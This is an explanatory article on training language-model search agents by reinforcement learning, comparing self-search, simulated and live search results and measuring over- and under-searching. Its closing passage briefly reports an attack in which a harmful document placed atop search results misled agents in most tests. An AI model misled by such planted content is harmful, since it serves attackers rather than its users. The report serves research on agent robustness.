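# Why language models trained to search still answer from memory, and the gap between simulated and live web search

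## What is a search agent, and how is it trained by reinforcement learning?

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning in writing, sending queries to a search tool and reading the results, and then gives an answer. It can look a fact up or state it from its weights, the numbers set by training on huge amounts of text. What it can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. Researchers train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes many searches, and search engines charge for each one, so much of the training uses a substitute for the web. Some of the resulting models still answer from memory.

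Language models remember facts about famous subjects better than facts about obscure ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose fame was measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects, where far smaller models did almost as well. Those models and percentages are long out of date, but the pattern is more useful. Larger models mostly knew more about famous subjects. Retrieving a Wikipedia passage helped most with obscure subjects, but a misleading passage could hurt the larger models' answers about famous ones. Always searching is therefore not obviously the right policy.

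In retrieval-augmented generation, the older way to supply outside text, a program searches once and gives the results to the model, which then answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents as the next step, in which the model itself decides when to search, what to search for and how to use the results. The difference matters most for multi-hop questions, where the second query depends on the answer to the first.

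### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a design and a prompt that many later papers copy. The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between "think" tags, any query between "search" tags and its final answer between "answer" tags. Search results appear between "information" tags. The model may search any number of times if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and may answer directly if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues left out any instruction to search because they wanted to see what behaviour training would produce by itself.

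One test question asks for the city and state where a singer was born, but identifies the singer only by her women's fragrance, Curious. The model must first identify the singer, then find her birthplace. It writes out what it needs to find, followed by the query "Curious fragrance information" between search tags. When the closing search tag appears, the surrounding program pauses the model, sends the query to the search tool, and inserts the top passages (three by default) into the text. The model then continues with all the text so far in view. One passage names Britney Spears, so the model searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and gets a biography that mentions McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search, on the location of McComb, and then writes "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer tags.

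Jin and colleagues interpret that third search as the model checking its work. It could just as easily have been unnecessary, since the state was already in the biography. Their default limit is four actions, so three searches and an answer use them all. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink, which also counts as an action.

For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained a model on the same data to reason without a search tool. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which is Beyoncé's birthplace, so only the first hop was wrong. A model whose weights linked Curious to Britney Spears could have started with the second query, and one whose weights also held her birthplace could have answered without searching. Both would have reached the same correct answer as the model that searched for both facts.

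### How the reward changes the model

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first reasoning step to the final answer. Jin and colleagues score each rollout with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward gives no separate credit for writing a good query or finding a passage that supports the answer.

They use exact match to decide whether an answer is right. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test, defined exact match as the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Current versions also ignore capital letters. If the only reference is "McComb, Mississippi", then "McComb" scores zero. A softer score, F1, gives credit for overlapping words. It is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. "McComb" would get 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

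A popular algorithm for turning rewards into changes of the weights is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

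where std is the standard deviation. Jin and colleagues used groups of five. Suppose two of five rollouts on the Curious question end in the right answer and three don't. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82. Had only one rollout been right, its advantage would have been +2 and the others' −0.5, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one. And if all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

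Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The superfluous third search about McComb gets the same +1.22 as the first, indispensable one. GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase, for each token $t$,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding further change in that direction once the ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1, and Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.2. A small penalty also helps keep the model close to where it started.

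The main alternative to GRPO is an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. GRPO saves a good deal of memory by omitting that network, but it may be less stable. In Jin and colleagues' runs, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed during long training and PPO's did not. They used PPO by default, and their best 7-billion-parameter model was trained with it.

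### Why the search results stay out of the loss

A rollout contains both text that the model wrote and passages that the program pasted in. Applying the update rule to all of it would train the model on the pasted passages too, which has little to do with learning to search. A successful rollout on the Curious question would train the model to recite an encyclopaedia entry on the perfume's floral notes, and a failed one would make the model less likely to write true sentences that it had only been shown.

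Jin and colleagues therefore compute the training loss only on tokens the model wrote, leaving out those that came from the search tool, a step known as loss masking. The retrieved passages stay in the model's context and influence what it writes next, but training no longer rewards or punishes the model for their wording. Masking raised average exact match over seven tests from 34.3% to 43.1% for their 7-billion-parameter model, and from 26.2% to 30.3% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, got a smaller gain from masking, from 34.5% to 36.1%, with a different model and invented search results.

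With the mask in place, Jin and colleagues' model learned to search from rewards for its answers alone. It made more searches as training progressed. It scored 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for one-shot retrieval and 27.6% for the model trained to reason without a search tool. All three started from models of the same family and size (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B).

### Four sources of search results

Nothing in this procedure requires the text between the information tags to come from the web. Researchers have used four sources.

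The cheapest source of search results is the model itself. In self-search, the model writes both the query and the results from memory. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "full-sim" search in *SSRL*. A simulated engine is a separate language model that invents results on request, as in the work of Sun and colleagues. Fan and colleagues call this "semi-real". A local retriever returns real passages from a fixed collection, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Jin and colleagues used. Live search sends the queries to a working engine such as Google.

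Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SearchGym* that live search would cost over $500 for one pass through 30,000 training questions. With 8 rollouts per question and an average of 3 searches per rollout, each pass needs about 720,000 calls to the search engine. Training often takes several passes (theirs took five), and researchers seldom get everything right in the first run.

That estimate implies about $0.70 per 1,000 searches. Sun and colleagues give a much higher price, about $9 per 1,000. They count roughly 64,000 searches in a short training run and calculate a cost of $586.70 from the price list of SerpAPI, a company that resells Google results. At that rate, the 720,000 calls would cost about $6,600. The price of live search affects whether simulation saves money. Sun and colleagues spent between $17.70 and $70.80 on rented processors to simulate the same 64,000 searches,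 depending on the size of the simulating model. That is far less than $586.70, but if live search costs only $0.70 per 1,000 searches, their largest simulator is more expensive per query.

| Source of results | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Self-search | No search fees; computing time for the extra text | Nothing comes from outside the model, so gaps in memory become gaps in the results |
| Simulated engine | About $0.28 to $1.11 per 1,000 queries in rented processors (Sun and colleagues) | Resembles a results page, but a model invented the contents |
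| Local retriever | No fee per query; hardware to store and search the collection | Real text, but limited to one collection frozen at one date |
| Live search | About $0.70 (Zhang and colleagues) to $9 (Sun and colleagues) per 1,000 queries | The working web, with irrelevant and changing pages |

Besides the price of live search, Sun and colleagues object that the quality of its results is unpredictable, which makes training less stable. With a local retriever, according to Zhang and colleagues, an old copy of Wikipedia can disagree with the answer key, so that training penalizes sound reasoning or rewards a made-up answer that happens to match. They add that such a collection largely overlaps with the text modern models were trained on. A model may then already remember what it is supposed to learn to look up.

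### The tests and how to read the scores

Most papers on search agents use the same handful of tests. Three of these consist mostly of questions that need a single lookup. Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google queries, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects. Models can answer far more questions from memory on some of these tests than on others. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model without a search tool scored 53.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 63.8% for its counterpart with one. On PopQA, the scores were 20.2% and 45.7%. A high score on TriviaQA is therefore rather weak evidence that a model has searched well.

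Multi-hop questions are meant to be harder to answer in one step. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions that each require several Wikipedia pages. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) used templates and logical rules to generate the 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) questions from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, because many questions in earlier sets had turned out not to need several hops. For the same reason, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chained single-hop questions into 25,000 questions of two to four hops, in which one step depends on the answer to another. Bamboogle has 125 questions, all two-hop and written by hand. According to *OptiSet* (2026), the evidence for them is in Wikipedia, but typing the whole question into a search engine often fails. With so few questions,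 small differences in score are weak evidence. Jin and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models scored 52.8% with search and 48.8% without, a difference of five questions.

Two further tests involve browsing the open web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced 466 practical questions for AI assistants, some of which also involve images or other tools. People answered 92% of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Two years later, an agent built on Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on the public questions (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues tested their search agents on the 103 public questions that need only text.

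Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same test. Some researchers replace exact match with a second language model that judges whether an answer means the same as the reference. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averages 43.1% by exact match in their own paper and 52.6% in a paper by Zhang and colleagues, who used such a judge and also gave the model more passages per search. The judge may therefore not account for the whole difference.

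The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, Fan and colleagues sample $K$ attempts at each question, count the correct ones, $C$, and average

$$1 - \binom{K-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}$$

over all questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $K$ are all wrong. For the five rollouts above, two of them correct, pass@1 is 40% and pass@3 is 90%. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 on the single-hop and multi-hop tests but pass@4 on GAIA, so the 42.7% that their 7-billion-parameter agent reached there is the share of questions it got right at least once in four tries.

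## What happened when models trained on their own memory were given a live search engine?

A model trained by self-search has only ever read search results that it wrote itself. In August 2025, Fan and colleagues tested whether models trained with their method, self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL), could use a real search engine. Three of the four models trained with answer keys scored higher once real results replaced the invented ones. The researchers also gave a live engine to two models trained without answer keys, and neither improved. Both sent a single query before answering almost every question, even on a test whose questions need many.

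### How much could the models recall?

Self-search can only help a model find what its weights already hold, so Fan and colleagues first measured how much that was. They had 16 models attempt each question by self-search up to 1,024 times. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered 25.5% of questions correctly in a single attempt and 67.8% at least once in 1,024 attempts. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 13.5% and 59.4%. The growth was smooth enough to fit a simple curve,

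$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where $c$ is pass@$k$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ is −1.263 and $b$ is −0.183, which gives 28% for one attempt and 70% for 1,024.

These figures overstate the models' knowledge. One HotpotQA question asks whether two film directors had the same nationality, and a model that guesses 1,024 times will almost certainly say "yes" at least once. Since a user wants a single answer, Fan and colleagues also tried taking the most common answer from each set of attempts, but accuracy rose only marginally as they added attempts. They suggest that the models may keep repeating the same wrong answers. They also tried making the models write more by adding "Wait, wait, wait" after each response to prompt them to reconsider, but this gave no better results than using the same number of tokens on fresh attempts.

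### How SSRL trains a model

SSRL uses reinforcement learning to help a model recall more of this knowledge in a single attempt. The prompt is close to Jin and colleagues', but the model writes the whole rollout in one go, including the search results. In one example, a trained model checks whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera. It writes a query for each name, then a search result that wrongly places Dictyosperma, a palm, in the asparagus family. Both names are genera, so its final answer of "yes" is still right.

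The reward depends almost entirely on that final answer. A right answer earns 1 if it is in the required format and 0.9 if it isn't, while a wrong answer earns 0.1 or 0. The format term is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify it. Suppose all five rollouts on a question are wrong and three are in the correct format. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about +0.82 for the three correctly formatted rollouts and −1.22 for the other two, as large as if three rollouts had been right and two wrong. The model therefore gets a strong push towards correct formatting even on questions it can't answer.

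A model can pass Fan and colleagues' format check without searching. The check requires a block of results after every query, so a rollout with some reasoning, an answer and no queries passes. Most of their models kept searching anyway. The exception was Qwen3, a newer family from Alibaba, whose number of searches fell to zero late in training. Fan and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, or to a clash between their prompt and the format in which Qwen3 had originally learned to call tools.

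Loss masking improved scores here too, even though the model had written the masked text itself. Which model wrote the search results mattered more than masking. When a frozen copy of the starting model wrote them, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B ended at 22.4% instead of 43.1%. In ordinary SSRL, the searcher and its simulated search engine share the same weights and change together, whereas Google doesn't adapt to the model.

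Fan and colleagues trained their models on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, with five rollouts per question. Training took less than a fifth as long as it did with Sun and colleagues' simulated engine. GRPO beat PPO by 43.1% to 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Jin and colleagues had preferred PPO. Extra rollouts cost less when there are no search engine fees.

Fan and colleagues conclude that SSRL outperforms training with external search, but their results only partly support this. Llama-3.1-8B trained with SSRL averaged 43.1% across six tests from memory alone, while the best versions trained with Sun and colleagues' and Jin and colleagues' methods averaged 41.5% and 40.4% with Google. But the lead comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without it, SSRL averages 40.9%, against 41.8% and 41.3% for the other two methods. With Llama-3.2-3B, excluding Bamboogle turns SSRL's 1.2-point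 lead over Sun and colleagues' method into a deficit of about 3 points. On both Qwen2.5 models, SSRL was well behind even with Bamboogle included, scoring 30.2% against 37.7% on the 7-billion-parameter version. Still, a model with no search tool came surprisingly close to models that had one.

### Replacing invented results with real ones

Because SSRL uses the same tags as Jin and colleagues' agents, connecting a real search engine is easy. The program inserts real results, from Google or a local collection, where the model would have written its own. Fan and colleagues did this for up to $K$ searches per question and had the model answer any later ones from memory. They also cleaned the real results with simple rules that removed patterns absent from the training data, so the models didn't see the raw results.

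The table gives average exact match over the six tests, in per cent.

| Model | Memory only | One real search | Up to three | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, nearly 18 points, and ended well above the versions trained with the methods of Jin and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, even though its training included no real search results. This is good evidence that a model can learn to break up a question, write queries and read results without a search engine.

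Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best score from memory, got worse overall with real search. With up to three real searches, it lost 14.8 points on NQ and 17.8 on Bamboogle but gained 4.0 on 2Wiki. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differ too much from the results this model had learned to write for itself. The size of the loss is doubtful, however. The model made only 2.6 searches per question on average, so replacing up to three results should have nearly the same effect as replacing all of them. Yet its scores in the two settings differ by 4.7 points, compared with about a point at most for the other three models. Some of the fall to 35.5% is probably noise or a difference in set-up, and a loss of two or three points seems a safer estimate.

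In another experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced only the first or only the last search result with a real one, then let the model write a new answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a real first result raised the score from 30.2% to 36.5%, while a real last result lowered it to 28.2%. The two 3-billion-parameter models also gained about 5 points from a real first result and nothing from a real last one. Fan and colleagues see the first result as an anchor for what follows. This could mean that a model that starts from a false memory tends to stick to it even when it later sees real evidence. But the last search is often redundant. In one example with a live engine, a model looking up who was president when Citibank was founded finds the year, 1812, then finds James Madison, searches for his presidency and finally repeats its second query word for word, so changing the fourth result could hardly have affected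 the answer.

Live search made a much larger difference on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory. On a sample of 200 questions, the four models scored between 2.7% and 7.0% on their own and between 35% and 51% with real search results. Llama-3.1-8B was again the weakest with live search, but it still gained 28 points. Its loss on the other tests may therefore be due in good part to how many of those answers it already knew.

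### A rule for deciding when to search

If a model often knows the answer, paying for every search is wasteful. Fan and colleagues tried to save some of the cost by using the model's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy. At each token, the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every possible next token $v$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are about equally likely. Under the rule, the model uses live search if the entropy rises over the course of its initial query, and otherwise writes the results from memory. Fan and colleagues always sent the first query to the live engine, because real results had helped most there, so the rule applies only to later queries.

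Searches per question fell by 20% to 42%. Accuracy changed little for three of the models. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.6 points, Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.9 and Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.5. Qwen2.5-7B, which made the best use of live search, lost 3.4. The search counts include searches that the model answered from memory, so the saving in search fees could be larger.

On SimpleQA, a harder test of the rule, the models' memories were almost always wrong, so a good rule would have used live search for nearly every question. All four models scored 2.5 to 6 points lower with the rule than with live search alone. The rule relies on the model's confidence in the wording of a query, which can be high even when the model would get the answer wrong.

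### Training without answer keys

Every training run so far had used an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which doesn't need one. The model attempts a question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Each attempt that gives that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. If three of five attempts at the Curious question end in "Houston" and two in "McComb, Mississippi", training reinforces "Houston".

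This worked well in mathematics, though it might seem likely to entrench mistakes. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. As a model improves, its majority answers improve too, and the trained model can score higher than majority voting did at the start. On a graded set of problems, a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level but only 17 on the hardest, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when the model lacks sufficient prior knowledge.

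Fan and colleagues combined TTRL with self-search. They trained on the questions from the six tests and BrowseComp together, making 32 attempts at each question in each of up to 80 passes. They kept the format reward but dropped the penalty that holds a model near its starting point. Answering from memory, Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.1% when trained with majority votes, up from 35.2% when trained with answer keys. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.2% to 48.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 1.7 points in the same set-up.

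The result for Llama-3.2-3B is hard to explain. After training, its single answers were right almost as often as the best of 1,024 attempts by the untrained model, although Fan and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped on such questions. In mathematics, a model whose majority answers are right on some problems can learn methods that carry over to others, but it is less clear how voting would correct a birthplace that the model usually gets wrong.

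### One query, then an answer

Fan and colleagues tested the two smallest models with live search, and it did not help them. In the table, the rows for answer keys show results with up to three real searches, and all scores are in per cent.

| Model and training | Test | Memory only | Live search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, answer keys | Six tests | 35.2 | 41.9 | +6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, majority vote | Six tests | 56.1 | 54.5 | −1.6 |
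| Qwen2.5-3B, answer keys | Six tests | 26.0 | 32.8 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, majority vote | Six tests | 43.5 | 42.9 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, majority vote | BrowseComp | 6.2 | 4.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, majority vote | BrowseComp | 3.9 | 1.4 | −2.5 |

The losses on the six tests are small, but it is striking that live search didn't help, since the same two models had each gained about 7 points from it after training with answer keys.

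Fan and colleagues found that the models stopped after one search on almost every question. Models trained with answer keys had averaged between 1.9 and 3.0 searches when all their results were real. The models also usually made only one query on BrowseComp, whose questions, according to *AgentFugue* (2026), are deliberately written so that a single search cannot reach the answer.

The trained models also now tended to name a candidate first and then check whether it fitted the clues, instead of following the usual order of using the clues to find a candidate. Fan and colleagues first mention this habit as an interesting feature of the smaller models, which did better on BrowseComp, but later list it among the signs that TTRL leaves models over-reliant on internal knowledge and slow to adapt to a real environment. Both views are reasonable, because guessing and checking can be a sensible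 strategy on BrowseComp if the check uses outside evidence, but evidence the model writes itself can't independently confirm its guess.

Fan and colleagues also found that training collapsed more often when the reward came from majority votes rather than answer keys. They attribute this to the model's behaviour becoming unexpectedly deterministic. A majority vote rewards whatever the model already tends to answer, so it could plausibly make the model rely more on memory.

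### The footballer and the 76 goals

An example in the appendix of Fan and colleagues' paper illustrates the problem. The BrowseComp question is how many league goals a professional footballer had scored for the club he left in the 2010s, when he joined a new club in exchange for another player. It includes several clues about the two men. The correct answer is 76.

Without a search engine, the TTRL-trained Llama-3.2-3B begins with the query "Professional football player transferred in 2010s", which describes thousands of people. It then writes a search result about Daniel Sturridge. According to this text, Sturridge moved from Manchester City to Liverpool in 2013, left in 2019, became a coach at Middlesbrough in 2020 and had scored 76 league goals for Manchester City. The model answers "76", which is marked correct.

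Almost everything that leads to the answer is wrong. The model chose a famous name and changed the clues to fit it. Sturridge actually joined Liverpool from Chelsea, and the career the model invented for him includes no exchange of players. The question says the other player finished his career in a town with a castle, but the model applies that clue to Sturridge.

With live search, the model sends the same query. The engine returns a passage about Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Manchester United to Real Madrid and a list of the best transfers in American college football. The model then writes that it has found the player, without naming anyone. It mentions several things it could look up next, looks up none of them and answers "105".

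The query was useless, but that hadn't mattered in training, when the model wrote its own search results. The model had the whole question in its context and could produce a candidate answer whatever the query was, whereas a search engine receives only the query. Fan and colleagues similarly observe that, within one turn, a web search engine cannot supply information as flexibly as a language model can.

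The example also makes the 6.2% score on BrowseComp less impressive. The correct answer, 76, was more likely a lucky guess that won the vote than a fact the model recalled, since the story it generated was false. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answer key, because BrowseComp came out after Llama-3.2. If many of the other correct answers were also lucky guesses, part of the fall to 4.1% comes from live search results disrupting them. One example can't establish how common this was, though it is the one Fan and colleagues chose to print.

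### How much weight can the finding bear?

These results are hard to interpret mainly because the TTRL models trained on the test questions themselves. They never saw the answer keys, but they could practise each question up to 2,560 times, while the models trained with answer keys had practised on separate questions from two of the datasets. This makes the jump from 35.2% to 56.1% an unfair comparison. It also makes it harder to tell why the TTRL models didn't gain from live search, since a model that has settled on an answer to a question has less use for a search engine when the same question comes up again. The majority-vote version of Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse with live search, but its score of 54.5% was still well above the 41.9% of the version that had gained from it. A test on new questions would help show whether the models have a general habit of not searching or are just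 familiar with these questions, but Fan and colleagues don't report one.

Familiarity explains less on BrowseComp. Both models were wrong on more than 90% of those questions even after practising them, so they had plenty of reason to search again, though it is unclear whether doing so would have helped. Fan and colleagues tested WebSailor-3B, an agent of the same size made for web search, on 250 BrowseComp questions, and it got five right (2.0%). Small models of that period did so poorly on this test that a low score with live search is weak evidence about the method that trained them, and the single query is better evidence.

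The differences are also small in absolute terms. Nearly all the scores on the five larger tests are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions per test. If so, Llama-3.2-3B got about 36 fewer of the 2,625 questions right with live search, with losses on all six tests. Qwen2.5-3B got about ten more right with live search than without it. Its average fell only because it lost 7.8 points on Bamboogle, which counts as much as tests four times its size. Both results are therefore better described as "no gain" than as "a loss".

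If the BrowseComp scores cover all 1,266 questions, Llama-3.2-3B fell from about 78 correct answers to 52, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from about 49 to 18. At least the second drop looks too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But Fan and colleagues report one score for each model, and a second training run might have gone differently, especially since they found the method prone to collapse.

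The researchers also give no count of searches for the TTRL models. They say only that almost all questions took one search. They tested live search on two 3-billion-parameter models from 2024, but not on the larger models they had also trained with TTRL. The finding is clear for those two models and suggestive for others.

### Replies and related results

The finding attracted little attention at first. *More-Efficient Agentic Search*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented SSRL as successfully transferring skills from simulation to the web. It reported that three of the four models had improved with Google and did not mention the models trained by majority vote. There seem to be no direct replications, but several papers from 2026 are relevant to parts of the finding.

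Later research has supported the claim that reinforcement learning can improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models do not reason in the most useful way when recalling a fact, and that rewarding correct answers improves this reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning also improves direct recall, without a chain of reasoning. SSRL's high scores from memory are therefore less surprising than they were in 2025.

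The newer evidence on majority votes is mixed. The developers of PRIME-RL's *TTRL* report in their project notes that follow-up work found training without answer keys particularly well suited to adapting a model to a test and to measuring what it already knows. Neither use requires the model to learn anything from outside. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from one round to the next, and proposes checking answers with a tool before rewarding them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found mathematics problems where the starting model's majority answer was right but was lost in training.

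Small models may also search too little regardless of how they are trained. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) studied a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained to imitate a teacher model, without majority votes. On 16 of the 66 questions that the teacher answered correctly and the small agent got wrong, the agent both searched too little and made up facts. Model size could therefore explain some of what Fan and colleagues saw in their 3-billion-parameter models. It can't explain all of it, because the same two models searched more and gained from live results after training with answer keys.

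*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports the closest parallel, in a system where several agents divide up the work. One experiment trained the searching agent with rewards for the final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The trained system made no searches in any of 20,000 test runs, but produced reports and a final answer in more than 99% of them. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and other training choices may have contributed. But it involved no majority vote, so a search agent can apparently stop searching under ordinary outcome rewards too.

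## Do models trained with a real retriever search too little or too much?

Most search too much on some questions and too little on others. Models trained with a local retriever and outcome rewards usually search at least once on every question, including many they could answer from memory. They also skip searches they need and state wrong facts instead. Published over-search rates for 7-billion-parameter models trained this way range from about 5% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things.

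### Counting needless and missing searches

One way to count is to split each rollout into steps, where each step settles one sub-question with or without a search. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, define over-search as a search step whose answer the model could have worked out from its memory and the earlier steps. Under-search is a step without a search that ends in a wrong answer. The two rates are

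$$\text{over-search rate} = \frac{\text{needless search steps}}{\text{all search steps}}, \qquad \text{under-search rate} = \frac{\text{wrong steps without a search}}{\text{all steps without a search}}$$

The under-search and over-search rates have different denominators, so one model can do badly on both. Suppose an agent working on the Curious question assumes from memory that the singer is Beyoncé, then searches for Beyoncé's birthplace, which it already knows. The first step is under-search and the second is over-search. The rollout contains one search, and neither fault can be detected from that count alone.

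To measure over-search, Wu and colleagues stopped each rollout just before a search, told the model to use its own knowledge, and checked whether it gave the same answer as it had after searching. To measure under-search, they gave GPT-4o, a stronger model, the sub-questions that the agent had answered without searching, and counted how often the two disagreed. On four multi-hop tests, 27.7% of the search steps of a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model were unnecessary, and 34.0% of its steps without a search were wrong. For R1-Searcher, another agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 20.2% and 63%.

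Both measures are rough. If the model gives the same wrong answer with and without a search, the step counts as over-search, though a better query might have helped. A reasoning error counts as under-search even if no search could have prevented it. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a judge sees the whole rollout and the correct answer. The judge counts under-search only if the model should have searched again before answering. The rate was still 35.6% for an agent trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, so bad reasoning can't explain all of the under-search.

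Small changes to the over-search test make a large difference to the measured rate. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model each search query as a separate question, without the earlier steps. Their 7-billion-parameter agents trained without the paper's new reward had over-search rates of only 5.2% with GRPO and 7.6% with PPO. Under-search stayed high, at 43.3% and 33.9%. Part of the drop in over-search probably comes from the test. When a search repeats something an earlier search found, this test counts it as needless only if the model can answer from memory, because the model can't see the earlier result.

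The abstract of *HiPRAG* nevertheless compares the two measures directly and claims a reduction from over 27% to 2.3%. By the paper's own measure, the rate for that model fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

A simpler measure compares the number of searches with the number of hops in the question. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched more times than there were hops on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and fewer times on 8.8%. For R1-Searcher, the figures were 10.6% and 21.8%. But matching the number of hops doesn't ensure that a model makes the right searches. R1-Searcher matched it on 67.6% of the questions and got about two thirds of those wrong.

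### An agent that searches every time

The highest over-search figure comes from counting whole questions instead of steps. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the official 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on the usual seven tests. The model searched on every question and averaged 39.4% by exact match. They then prompted it to answer the same questions from memory and counted 27.6% as answerable that way.

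Lin and colleagues turn this into a score for the decision to search. They treat "search not needed" as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of the questions answered without a search that the model really could answer from memory. Recall, here, is the share of memory-answerable questions on which it didn't search. The score combines precision, $P$, and recall, $R$:

$$F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

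Search-R1 never skipped a search, so its recall and its score were both zero. Lin and colleagues also trained two 3-billion-parameter models by the same method. The one trained from Qwen2.5 scored 0.1 out of 100, and the one from Llama-3.2 scored 2.1.

The score of zero makes always searching look worse than it is. Searching was the right decision on the other 72.4% of questions, but the score doesn't count those decisions. A model that never searched would have a precision of 27.6% and a recall of 100%, so the formula would give it about 43%. (The paper's table lists 27.6% for such a model, which is its accuracy, not the result of the formula.) Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the questions that need a search and those that don't, is 50% for both policies, no better than chance.

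The audit is therefore good evidence that Search-R1 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question, but it isn't evidence that the model would answer better if it searched less. Among the methods Lin and colleagues compared on the smaller Qwen model, Search-R1 had the highest accuracy, at 38.1%. Their own agent made about a third fewer searches and scored 36.0%.

Needless searches waste money and time, and they can expose an agent to bad pages. When Lin and colleagues placed a harmful document at the top of the first set of results, the attack succeeded in 91.7% of tests against Search-R1 and 76.7% against the agent that searched less.

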